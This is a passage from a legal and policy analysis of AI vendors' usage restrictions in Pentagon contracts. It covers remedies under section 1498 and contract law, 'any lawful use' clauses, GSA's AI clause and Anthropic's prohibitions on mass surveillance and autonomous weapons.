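SpaceX and Microsoft could restrict their services because they ran them, but neither could directly see what the customer was doing with them. As a result, SpaceX's speed limits were crude, and Microsoft's more selective decision took weeks and depended partly on outside evidence. If the contract lets it read prompts, an AI developer that hosts its own model could in principle see more than either company, because prompts often reveal the customer's purpose.

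Whether a supplier's limit changed what the military did depended more on whether the military could find a substitute than on who hosted the service. Microsoft's decision left the Israeli unit free to look for another cloud provider, and Google's departure did not stop Maven. SpaceX's limits kept interceptors on the ground or out of range because Ukraine had no alternative supplier. This is awkward for vendors because a restriction is most likely to prevent a use when the customer cannot replace the supplier, which is also when the Pentagon has the best case that no company should hold such power over a military operation.

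Vendors can answer that a customer with alternatives loses little when one company declines to help, so there is less reason to punish the refusal. This defence fits Microsoft's conduct fairly well, since the company investigated first and left unrelated services running. It is a poor fit for the Starshield limits, because Ukrainian troops had no warning and no equivalent service, and weeks later even the members of Congress who oversee the program could not find out who had made the decision.

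## Remedies when the military exceeds its licence

SpaceX and Microsoft could enforce their limits by changing services they ran. A developer that has handed over a copy of its model must rely on the law, unless a guardrail blocks the forbidden use. If the developer learned that the Pentagon had put the model into a fully autonomous weapon in breach of the licence, it would probably want a court to stop the use. But federal law generally offers only money, often years later, and the amount depends on what the developer lost.

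### Copyright claims against the government

A copyright owner can seek an injunction, a court order to stop, against a private company that copies software without permission, but cannot get one against the United States. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the "exclusive action" for infringement by the government is a suit for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government.

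The rule resembles the government's power to take private land for a road if it pays the owner. It lets the Pentagon keep using software while a court decides how much it owes the owner, so a copyright dispute cannot halt an operation. This suits an owner who mainly wants to be paid, but works much less well for a vendor that prohibited autonomous weapons and did not want to sell that use at any price.

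The statute also covers contractors that act for the government with its authorisation or consent. If Palantir made unlicensed copies of Claude with the Pentagon's consent, Anthropic would have to sue the United States for infringement, and could not use copyright law to get an order against Palantir. But the statute does help a developer that sells through an integrator, because the developer can sue the government for infringement even if the two have no contract.

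A claim about a secret operation could also fail for other reasons. The owner cannot recover for infringement more than three years before it sued, not counting the time the agency spends considering a written claim. The statute also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so the government could object if the copying happened on a computer at an overseas base.

The owner must also register its copyright before suing. In the Federal Circuit's *HEALTHeSTATE, LLC v. United States* (2026), a health software company lost its copyright claim partly because it had knowingly given the Copyright Office inaccurate copies of its code. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would need careful records of which version it had registered.

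### Bitmanagement v. United States

The most useful precedent, the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), concerns making too many copies of software rather than using it for a forbidden mission. Bitmanagement is a German company that makes 3D graphics software. The US Navy used the company's program BS Contact Geo with a virtual-reality system for viewing naval bases. According to the opinion, the Navy bought 119 copies through a reseller between 2006 and 2012, for about $36,000 in total. Each copy came with a seat licence, which allows installation on one computer.

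Seat licences were awkward for the Navy because it could not approve a program for its secure network if each computer needed a key from Bitmanagement. In 2011 Bitmanagement proposed three ways to track use instead. The Navy preferred server tracking and suggested Flexera, a program it already had, which would limit how many people could use BS Contact Geo at the same time. The Navy could then install BS Contact Geo widely and use the usage figures to work out how many more licences to buy. They settled this largely by email and never signed an agreement that covered mass installation.

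In July 2013 the Navy began to install the program across its network, eventually on more than 429,000 computers, without buying any more copies. Flexera did not enforce the limit because it did not monitor the part of the program that ran inside a web browser.

Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. After a trial in 2019, the Court of Federal Claims found that the company's conduct had authorised the installations, and that the Navy owed it nothing. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that the Navy had an implied licence, but ruled that the licence applied only if the Navy used Flexera to track the copies. The Navy had not done this effectively, so its copying was infringement. Judge Pauline Newman wrote that Bitmanagement had hoped for wide installation, "but not as a gift to the United States". She agreed with the result but thought the Navy had no licence for mass copying.

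Bitmanagement asked for $85,913,400, or $200 for each of 429,567 copies. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400, plus compensation for the delay. The Federal Circuit upheld that sum in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). By then the case had taken more than eight years (Wilson, 2025, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*).

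To reach its figure, the trial court imagined the licence that the two sides would have negotiated in 2013, just before the infringement began. It considered their past deals, aims and bargaining power, and decided that they would have based the price mainly on use rather than on the number of copies. The Navy would have bought 597 more seat licences at $200 each ($119,400) and 100 floating licences, which users can share, at $350 each ($35,000).

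Bitmanagement's weak position in 2013 counted against it. Its yearly revenue was falling by about half, it was selling only a few licences a year for this program, and the Navy was one of the program's most important customers. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, so the court used the higher of the two known figures, 224 users, for the missing year. The judge was attracted to the argument that the Navy gained from the convenience of having the program on so many computers, but the company had never put a price on that convenience.

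### A larger claim and no punishment

The Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026) involved worse conduct by the government. In 2013 the Pentagon licensed TETRA, a program for linking military and veterans' medical records. The licence allowed one backup copy. The Pentagon had to monitor its own compliance because TETRA's tools for detecting unauthorised copies posed a security risk to government networks. AI developers have much the same difficulty monitoring compliance on classified systems.

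The Pentagon's lead contractor made thousands of extra copies. The government agreed to pay about $1.7 million for some of them, but during the negotiations an official ordered staff to delete other copies that the government had not acknowledged. The trial court later imposed about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroying the evidence.

4DD sought more than $5 billion. The trial court again imagined a negotiation and awarded $12.7 million, but in July 2026 the Federal Circuit told it to reconsider. The trial judge had let the Pentagon bargain as if both sides had known in 2013 that officials would later cancel the project. The award also included $150,000 based on the damages that a private company might owe for wilful infringement. The appeals court ruled that section 1498 allows compensation but not punishment, so the Pentagon owes no more for knowingly exceeding a licence than for doing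 so by accident.

The law firm Wiley wrote in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) that the ruling on hindsight could meaningfully increase 4DD's award, but warned vendors that even massive copying does not automatically entitle them to the contract price for each copy. 4DD has asked the full court to rehear the case, as Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*.

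### Infringement or a broken promise

A vendor can use section 1498 only if the forbidden use infringes its copyright. A copyright owner who grants a licence normally gives up the right to sue the customer for infringement and has to sue for breach of contract instead. But if the licence depends on a condition that the customer fails to meet, the customer has no permission and its copying is infringement.

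Courts presume that a term is only a promise unless the parties clearly intended a condition. The Federal Circuit treated the Flexera term as a condition because it could see no other reason for Bitmanagement to allow mass copying free of charge. A usage policy stating that the customer "will not use the model for mass surveillance" looks more like a promise. A vendor would have a better argument that the policy is a condition if the licence allowed the customer to copy and run the model only while complying with the policy.

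Even a carefully drafted licence might not give the vendor a useful copyright remedy, because copyright does not cover every use of a program. If the Pentagon runs a properly licensed copy in a forbidden operation, the only new copy may be the temporary one in the computer's memory, and the trial court in 4DD valued memory copies at $0. If the model stays on the vendor's servers, the Pentagon might not copy it at all. It is also unclear how far copyright protects model weights, because a training process produced them, not a programmer.

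If exceeding the licence is only a breach of contract and not copyright infringement, the vendor needs a contract with the government to bring a claim, and a developer that sells through an integrator often has none. The vendor also cannot claim the minimum damages set by copyright law, although these are only $750.

### Contract claims

A vendor with an ordinary procurement contract brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act by sending it in writing to the contracting officer. If the officer rejects the claim, the vendor can go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

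HEALTHeSTATE's contract claim also failed, in a decision that does not bind later courts. The company argued that the government had broken the end-user licence in a program for veterinary records. But the prime contractor had set up the program so that users never saw the licence. According to the Federal Circuit, nobody with authority to bind the government had seen it either, so there was no contract. An AI developer could lose the same way if an integrator's interface hides its usage policy.

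The company had also failed to ask for a definite sum. It offered four ways to calculate what the government owed, one of which gave a range of 25 to 50 percent of the value of the prime contractor's awards. An officer could not have settled the claim by paying any particular amount.

The FAR's definition of a claim includes requests to interpret a contract as well as demands for money, so a vendor could file a claim asking what "fully autonomous weapons" covers. A favourable answer would make it harder for officials to defend the same use again, but it would not be an order to stop.

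The FAR's standard commercial clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), requires the vendor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved. If the contract required updates and the vendor withheld them in protest, the Pentagon could terminate the contract for cause and seek damages.

The Starshield disruptions show why the Pentagon wants this rule, but the rule can also require a vendor to keep supporting a use that the vendor believes the contract forbids. Tillipman argues that the government is often the only one interpreting the contract when it matters, and that the disputes process may not produce an answer until months or years after the contested use.

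### Who may change or end the contract

The Pentagon cannot delete a usage restriction from a commercial contract on its own, because the standard clause requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in terms. But under many noncommercial contracts, the government can order certain changes and settle the cost afterwards.

The government can end a commercial contract at any time "for its sole convenience". It then pays for the share of the work already done, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination, but not for the rest of the contract. The Pentagon can therefore tell a vendor to drop a restriction or lose the remaining work without breaching the contract. The standard clause gives the vendor no matching right to leave, so a vendor that wants to be able to withdraw after a forbidden use has to negotiate that right.

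None of these contract rules applies automatically to an other transaction agreement. As Tillipman explains, the Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, and the parties have only the dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies they negotiate. A vendor with enough bargaining power could obtain a right to suspend service after a breach, or a quick decision from a reviewer with security clearance, but one in a hurry could end up with no workable remedy. Section 1498 would still cover infringement, since it does not depend on the type of contract.

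### An invented example: one forbidden operation

Suppose a developer licenses a model to the Pentagon for $10 million a year. The price is fixed, as the FAR's *Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) prefers for commercial purchases. The Pentagon runs the model on its own computers. The licence prohibits fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon uses the model in one for a single day.

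The developer has lost no fees and paid no extra computing costs, so it needs another measure of its loss. Suppose a competitor charges $13 million a year for a similar model without the restriction, and a foreign customer cancels a $5 million contract after reading about the operation.

| Basis of the claim | Amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One day's share of the $10 million fee | About $27,400 | The Pentagon has already paid it |
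| One day's share of the extra $3 million for an unrestricted licence | About $8,200 | Developers don't normally sell such licences by the day |
| The full extra price for a year | $3 million | The Pentagon used the wider permission for only one day |
| Minimum damages under copyright law | $750 | The use must infringe copyright |
| The cancelled foreign contract | $5 million | The developer must prove the cause, and a court may consider the loss too indirect |

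The $3 million claim is probably the developer's best chance of a substantial award. In Bitmanagement, the court asked which licences the Navy would have bought, and the Pentagon could not have bought this licence for a single day. But under that method the court assumes that both sides would have made a deal, and the developer says it would have refused. The developer could argue that it would have agreed only for an enormous price, but a court would want evidence from real licences. The military value of the operation would not help much, because the Federal Circuit measures the owner's loss rather than the government's gain.

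The developer could try to avoid these problems by negotiating a fixed payment for each breach. Courts generally enforce such a payment only if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, which this developer would struggle to show.

The developer also has to consider how the Pentagon might respond. If the Pentagon ended the contract halfway through the year, it would owe about $5 million for the first six months, plus some termination charges. The developer would lose the other $5 million. It might reasonably decide that a claim for $8,200, or even an uncertain one for $3 million, was not worth the risk.

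### Harm to people outside the contract

These figures exclude harm to people whom the weapon might have killed by mistake or whose movements a forbidden surveillance system exposes, because the developer did not suffer that harm and cannot recover money for it. Damages therefore seem likely to deter very little, since an agency can owe little for breaking the restriction even when the harm to others is enormous.

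The inference is sound for damages, but victims may have other protection. Tillipman points out that constitutional limits and surveillance law apply to the government whatever its contracts say. Damages are therefore weakest against a use that is lawful but forbidden by the contract, where the vendor may be the only one with a claim. Those are also the cases in which a usage restriction adds to the law. The Pentagon could fairly reply that contract damages should not serve as a private penalty for a use Congress has allowed.

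The inference also assumes that officials weigh the likely damages before they act. Neither Bitmanagement nor 4DD shows that they do, or shows what a commander would do after learning that a planned operation would break a contract. In Bitmanagement, the Navy relied on a tracking program that did not work properly, and in 4DD, the contractor made its copies during routine development.

### Pressure outside the courts

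A clear restriction in a contract can influence a commander without a lawsuit. A military lawyer who finds "no fully autonomous weapons" in the signed contract has a simple reason to object, and anyone who overrules the lawyer may have to explain why. A vague term is less useful because officials can choose the reading that permits the operation. The lawyer also has to see the restriction, which is less likely if it appears only in an agreement between the developer and an integrator.

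Publicity can work much faster than a court. In March 2026 OpenAI announced changes to its new Pentagon agreement within days of signing it. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. Tillipman attributes the changes to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review. But the public knew about that deal. A forbidden use on a classified network would provoke no outcry unless someone revealed it, and doing so might be illegal.

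A right to terminate gives the vendor a serious threat, but termination withdraws the model from everyone, including users who respected the restriction, and does nothing about an operation that has already happened. The military may also refuse to give up a model it depends on. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. A vendor that tries to leave must consider the Pentagon's powers to compel or exclude a supplier.

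The vendor probably has the most leverage when its contract is up for renewal, if the Pentagon wants the next model and has no good substitute. The vendor can then raise its price or refuse to sell, without proving any loss in court. It could also demand the right to inspect usage records. That right may be worth more than higher damages, because a vendor that never learns of a breach cannot use any of these remedies.

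## "Any lawful use" clauses

A vendor can enforce a usage restriction, even weakly, only if it is in the contract. In January 2026, Hegseth set out to keep such restrictions out of the Pentagon's AI contracts. Two months later, GSA drafted a similar rule for the government-wide contracts it manages, then narrowed it after companies objected.

### The order of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's strategy memo was one of three that the Pentagon issued that day as part of an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services.

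The Pentagon can follow the first instruction without anyone's agreement by buying from vendors that have no such policy, but the second requires vendors to sign.

Hegseth gave no text for the clause beyond the three words, did not define "AI services", and did not say whether officials had to reopen existing contracts. The word "any" suggests that they had to, but officials cannot amend a commercial contract unless the vendor agrees.

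An "any lawful use" clause also doesn't require that a model perform every lawful task. A vendor could sign the clause and still deliver a model trained to refuse some permitted requests, such as a request for help with a strike. To prevent this, the Pentagon would need a second term about refusals, which GSA included in its first draft.

### The case for a single permission

Hegseth argued mainly that the military needed to move quickly. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This explains his general impatience with delay, but not why a ban on mass surveillance would slow anyone down. His plans for using the models support his case better.

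The Pentagon intends to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. It also wants AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Suppose models from five vendors contribute to one such system, each with its own usage policy. An officer would have to know which data each model may examine and whether its output may be used in a strike. In practice, the strictest policy would govern the whole system. If every contract instead permits "any lawful use", the officer has to ask only whether the law allows the operation, a question military lawyers already answer for other weapons.

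Common terms would also make models easier to replace. Hegseth told program managers to insist on open interfaces, so that another company could swap out a component without the prime contractor's help. A new model that fits the interface is still a poor replacement if its vendor prohibits half of the tasks. If every vendor permits the same uses, the Pentagon can choose among them on quality and price and avoid the dependence on one supplier that has cost it so much on the F-35.

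Vendors can reply that a lawful use may still be unwise, because permission to use a model does little for a commander if the model fails. A lawyer can approve an operation without knowing how often the model makes mistakes in that kind of work. The Pentagon could answer this objection by running rigorous tests of its own, but that answer is harder to rely on because Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers".

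### What followed by December 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have turned the order into a published DFARS clause or class deviation. Its class deviations on commercial purchases and data rights, which took effect about three weeks after the memo, left the vendor's public licence as the starting point for commercial software. Vendors have instead granted broad permissions in individually negotiated agreements. Officials may propose a standard text in those negotiations, but it would not yet be a rule.

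The Pentagon issued new guidance on buying AI on 20 October, but it is not the missing clause. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that it implements President Trump's 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, sent buyers three templates: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, and wording for solicitations and for contracts. Officials may adapt the templates to each purchase, but Tenaglia noted that compliance with the underlying directives is mandatory.

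As Harper describes it, the guidance does not address usage restrictions and bears on them only indirectly. An official who thinks a model refuses military requests because of its developer's values might call the refusal ideological, and could then ask for documents about how the developer trained it. That would be a strained use of the templates, since a refusal to select targets is neither untruthful nor obviously partisan.

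Hegseth's memo covered neutrality and usage policies in the same paragraph. Nine months later, buyers had published template wording for neutrality, but the part on usage policies seems to have remained a bargaining position backed by an internal order.

### How a policy becomes a contract term

An agency can bind vendors as a group by changing its regulations through notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version. Federal procurement law normally requires a comment period of at least 30 days for any purchasing policy that has a significant effect outside the agency or significant costs for contractors. An agency can skip this step temporarily if urgent and compelling circumstances make it impracticable.

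A class deviation is faster. In a memo on its rewritten rules, GSA (2026) requires its buyers to follow the text of a deviation instead of the regulation it replaces. Buyers therefore have to offer vendors the new clause even though no formal rulemaking has taken place. A vendor might argue that an agency cannot use a deviation to avoid public comment on a major new policy. That argument would be weaker if the agency had asked for comments anyway, as GSA did twice for its AI clause.

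Officials need a modification to change contracts that vendors have already signed, because a new regulation or deviation doesn't change them. GSA sends the same modification to every company on its schedules, and each company decides whether to accept it. The law firm Bradley (2026) advised vendors to use the 60-day window for accepting GSA's first draft to negotiate exceptions, because those that accepted without analysing the clause had probably waived the chance. A vendor that refuses may still eventually lose the business, because the government can end a commercial contract for its own convenience.

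### The Christian doctrine

The Pentagon has one more route, which does not depend on the vendor agreeing to the clause. Under the Christian doctrine, courts read certain mandatory clauses into government contracts that omit them. The doctrine is named after *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, a 1963 Court of Claims decision. The Army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, and the contractor claimed its expected profit. The contract had no clause that let the government cancel for convenience, but procurement regulations with the force of law required one. The court therefore read one into the contract, and the contractor lost most of its claim.

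Under the doctrine, courts read a missing clause into a contract only if a regulation makes the clause mandatory and the clause expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. Using a commercial contract does not necessarily prevent this. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), officials had ordered two buildings on the standard form for commercial purchases and left out the requirement for bonds that construction contractors must provide. The Federal Circuit read that requirement into the contracts.

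An "any lawful use" clause that rests only on Hegseth's memo would fail the first condition, because an order to officials is not a regulation. A class deviation would give the Pentagon a better argument, but the vendor could respond that a deviation adopted without full rulemaking lacks the force of law. If the Pentagon added the clause to the DFARS after notice and comment and made it mandatory for commercial software, the clause would satisfy the first condition for contracts signed from then on.

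The second condition would still be difficult to meet. The Pentagon could argue that civilian control of the armed forces is as deeply ingrained as any public policy, but the doctrine concerns procurement policy. The government has long told its buyers to accept commercial software on the vendor's usual terms. A 2026 clause that reverses this preference is hard to describe as deeply ingrained, though a court might still find it significant.

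Even if the argument succeeded, the doctrine would not normally add the clause to an agreement between a developer and an integrator, because it concerns contracts with the government. It is also hard to apply to "other transaction" agreements, which lie outside the procurement regulations. A vendor with an ordinary procurement contract therefore faces more risk from the doctrine than one that negotiated an agreement like Anthropic's.

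### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA came much closer than the Pentagon to removing vendors' limits by rule. On 6 March it proposed a clause for its schedule contracts. As Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out, GSA used its process for routine updates to those contracts instead of formal rulemaking. In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts connected the draft to the Anthropic dispute, describing the clause as turning the demand made of Anthropic into a standard term for every AI vendor.

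GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. Under the same text, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

GSA drafted the clause to override a vendor's licence. It designated the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which outranks the licence in GSA's contracts, and stated that the clause would prevail over any conflicting policy or commercial agreement. The prime contractor would be responsible for the conduct of any other company whose AI it used, so an integrator could not have excused a refusal by pointing to the developer's policy.

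The ban on refusals did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026), it would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is running. A vendor would have had to switch off a classifier that enforced its own policy, but could have left a trained refusal in place. This exception was sensible in that retraining is expensive and can have side effects, but it also gave vendors a reason to build their limits into the weights, where a government customer would find them hardest to adjust.

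Baker Botts pointed out that removing a model's refusals could conflict with the draft's requirement for truthful answers. Developers sometimes make a model refuse because they know it is unreliable on a subject, and without that refusal it might give a confident wrong answer. This supports the vendors' claim that some of their limits are about the model's competence.

Under the draft, an agency placing an order could agree with the vendor to revise the paragraph that contained both the licence and the ban on refusals. A vendor whose model a particular office badly wanted could therefore have negotiated its restriction back in, though it would have had to do so separately for each order.

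### What the comments changed

Companies objected quickly. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists their main complaints as the draft's broad scope, the unlimited licence, and a ban on foreign AI components that covered even open-source data and research. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, warned that heavy requirements could drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

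GSA's new draft, published on 17 June, removed the licence for any lawful purpose and limited the government to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained. The licence covered only features that the vendor sold commercially and that were needed for the contract. Vendors kept their base models and did not have to disclose weights, source code or trade secrets. GSA also renamed the clause, and the law firm Venable (2026) observed that the new name moved the emphasis from AI systems to the data inside them.

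The PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. Most of the remaining argument was about other matters. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the treatment of open-source AI and to the neutrality rules. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

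GSA issued the final version at the end of September, again as a class deviation, and required it for new contracts from 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described the changes since June in some detail and mentioned neither a return to the broad licence nor a ban on refusals. The table compares the first and last versions on the points that matter most for vendors' limits.

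| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Apparently as in June: the purposes and scope of the contract or order |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Prohibited, but no retraining required | No reported ban |
| Conflicting vendor terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Changes that weaken guardrails | Vendor gives notice within seven days | The same, for material changes |
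| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | No more than 25 percent of the affected order |

The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor's ban on autonomous weapons would plainly have conflicted with the March draft, which permitted every lawful use. If the final licence is as narrow as June's, the ban conflicts with it only if the order itself includes such weapons. An agency could then recover much of the March licence by describing the work in its order as "all lawful military purposes", so a vendor that wants to keep its restriction has to check the scope of each order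 at least as closely as the clause.

GSA was more worried about model changes that weaken guardrails than about ones that tighten them. The vendor must report a material change that reduces guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less accurate. A new refusal might also count if it degraded the model's performance, but the vendor could reply that the model was working as intended. The seven-day limit does not clearly require advance notice. In March, the seven days started when the vendor identified the change, which might be after users had noticed it.

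The March draft also required the vendor to make reasonable efforts to offer both the old model and its replacement for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version, so that agencies could test the replacement before losing the old model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the final clause still includes notice of changes, access to the successor and testing by the buyer. These terms protect an agency against sudden changes but don't give it control over how the next model behaves.

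GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which the Pentagon kept in its own guidance three weeks later. GSA now requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to train an accurate and objective model. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah" and said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the new wording still left some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The government can also test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined.

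A less noticed change could make usage restrictions harder to police. The final clause adds a category, "government usage context", for records that result from the government's use of a model and reveal how the government works or what it is doing. Tillipman had proposed something similar, to protect sensitive information that no single record would reveal. But a vendor would need these records to find out whether an agency had broken its usage policy. The March draft let vendors use government data only to perform and support the contract, or as officials expressly allowed, and required them to keep human review to a minimum. If the final clause limits the new category in the same way, a vendor might keep its usage restrictions but lose the right to check whether agencies follow them.

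### Military purchases under the GSA clause

GSA's clause applies to the Pentagon only when it buys through GSA. Alston & Bird said the clause was intended for GSA's governmentwide contracts, which include the schedules, a set of technology contracts and OASIS+, a family of contracts for professional services. The March draft defined "Government" as every body entitled to buy through GSA, so its licence would have covered both military and civilian offices. If an Army office orders a chatbot from a schedule, the final clause will apply to the order if the vendor's schedule contract includes it.

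That may take time for existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedules in an update on 6 November. If GSA gives vendors 60 days to accept, as it planned in the spring, some could wait until early January 2027 to do so. Contracting officers can propose the change to individual vendors sooner.

The clause does not apply to contracts that the Pentagon signs under its own rules, or to the other transaction agreements it made with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic in 2025. It therefore probably affects office software most directly, and the systems that caused the dispute least. It may matter more as a precedent. Bradley saw the March draft as a sign of where federal AI buying was heading, whatever the final wording. Vendors can also cite the final version, since the government's main civilian buyer asked for every lawful use and then accepted less.

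### What "lawful" leaves open

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide whether a use in a military operation is lawful, sometimes with advice from the Justice Department. Their opinions may be classified, and a vendor has no general right to see them. A vendor that thought a use was illegal could bring a contract claim, but probably too late to affect the operation. Courts are also reluctant to review military operations.

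The Pentagon can fairly say that this is true of everything it buys. Nobody expects a rifle manufacturer to approve the rules of engagement. Officials who break the law can face courts-martial or investigations by inspectors general and Congress, and a vendor could not replace any of these.

It is also unclear whether a use that violates the Pentagon's own policies can still be "lawful". Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it is not a statute. If a commander ignored the directive but broke no other rule, a vendor might call the use unlawful, while the Pentagon could say the commander had broken only an internal instruction. The parties could avoid this dispute by listing the directive in the contract among the laws that apply.

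The law may also change after the vendor signs. "Any lawful use" most naturally means any use that is lawful when it happens. Suppose a vendor grants this permission in 2026, relying on the directive, and a new secretary withdraws the directive in 2028. The contract now permits more uses, although the vendor has agreed to nothing new. A vendor could ask for the contract to apply the law as it stood on the day of signing. The Pentagon would object that its software would then follow different rules from the rest of its equipment, and that those rules would vary by contract date.

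The clause gives the least protection against uses that are already legal. Amodei fears that the law lets the government use AI to combine the records about Americans that it already buys. If so, an "any lawful use" clause permits that too, however carefully the contract defines "lawful". The two sides disagree about who should respond when technology makes an old legal power much stronger. The Pentagon would leave the response to Congress, while a vendor may not want to supply the technology until Congress acts.

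### Bills to limit military AI

Congress could narrow what "any lawful use" clauses permit by making some uses illegal. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two bans are close to Anthropic's prohibitions. The bill has not become law.

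Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons. A bipartisan 2023 bill would have prohibited spending on any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass, but the fiscal 2025 defense act included a milder statement of policy that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear decisions. New limits would most likely be part of the annual defense bill, and the Senate's version for fiscal 2027 had failed to reach the floor.

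Unlike a vendor's usage restriction, a statute would cover every model the Pentagon uses, including those from vendors with no restrictions, whether the model came directly from the developer or through an integrator. It would also address the complaint that companies are making rules for the armed forces. But Congress would have to define "autonomous" and "mass surveillance" as carefully as any vendor, and if the law let the defense secretary waive its limits in an emergency, they might not apply in the cases that worry vendors most.

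## Use terms that AI companies negotiated with the Pentagon

Congress has not put these limits into law, so whether the Pentagon may use a model for a lawful but disputed purpose depends on its agreement with each supplier. Much of the text of these agreements remains secret. OpenAI has published several clauses of its contract, and journalists have reported parts of Google's. Court records and company statements describe Anthropic's terms. For most of the other suppliers, the Pentagon has disclosed only the phrase "lawful operational use".

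### The agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on their models' performance and to run exercises to forecast the dangers of their own products.

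The Pentagon was therefore paying these companies for their judgement about where AI might fail, only months before it objected to limits that Anthropic based on such a judgement. The Pentagon can consistently want vendors' advice and refuse them a veto, but the contracts make it harder to argue that vendors have no relevant expertise. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts had contained little evidence and that reporting on their own products was a conflict of interest.

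### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's limits were in the usage policy that its platform partners accepted for Pentagon work. Public descriptions of them vary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the company as prohibiting "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", while Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging ...". Under that definition, the limit would allow Claude to propose a target to an officer who then decided whether to strike.

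Amodei did not define "mass" in the same way. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but it is unclear from his statement whether an analyst could, for example, study the movements of 5,000 Americans living near a missile base.

Both prohibitions go beyond existing law because they apply even to legal uses. If the two sides disagreed about what a prohibition meant, neither interpretation would be final, and a court or other reviewer might eventually have to decide. In practice, Pentagon staff would interpret the prohibitions first, since Anthropic could not see their prompts.

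The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in the fall of 2025, before Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" a general policy. The two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to AI models. According to the District Court, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept these two. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

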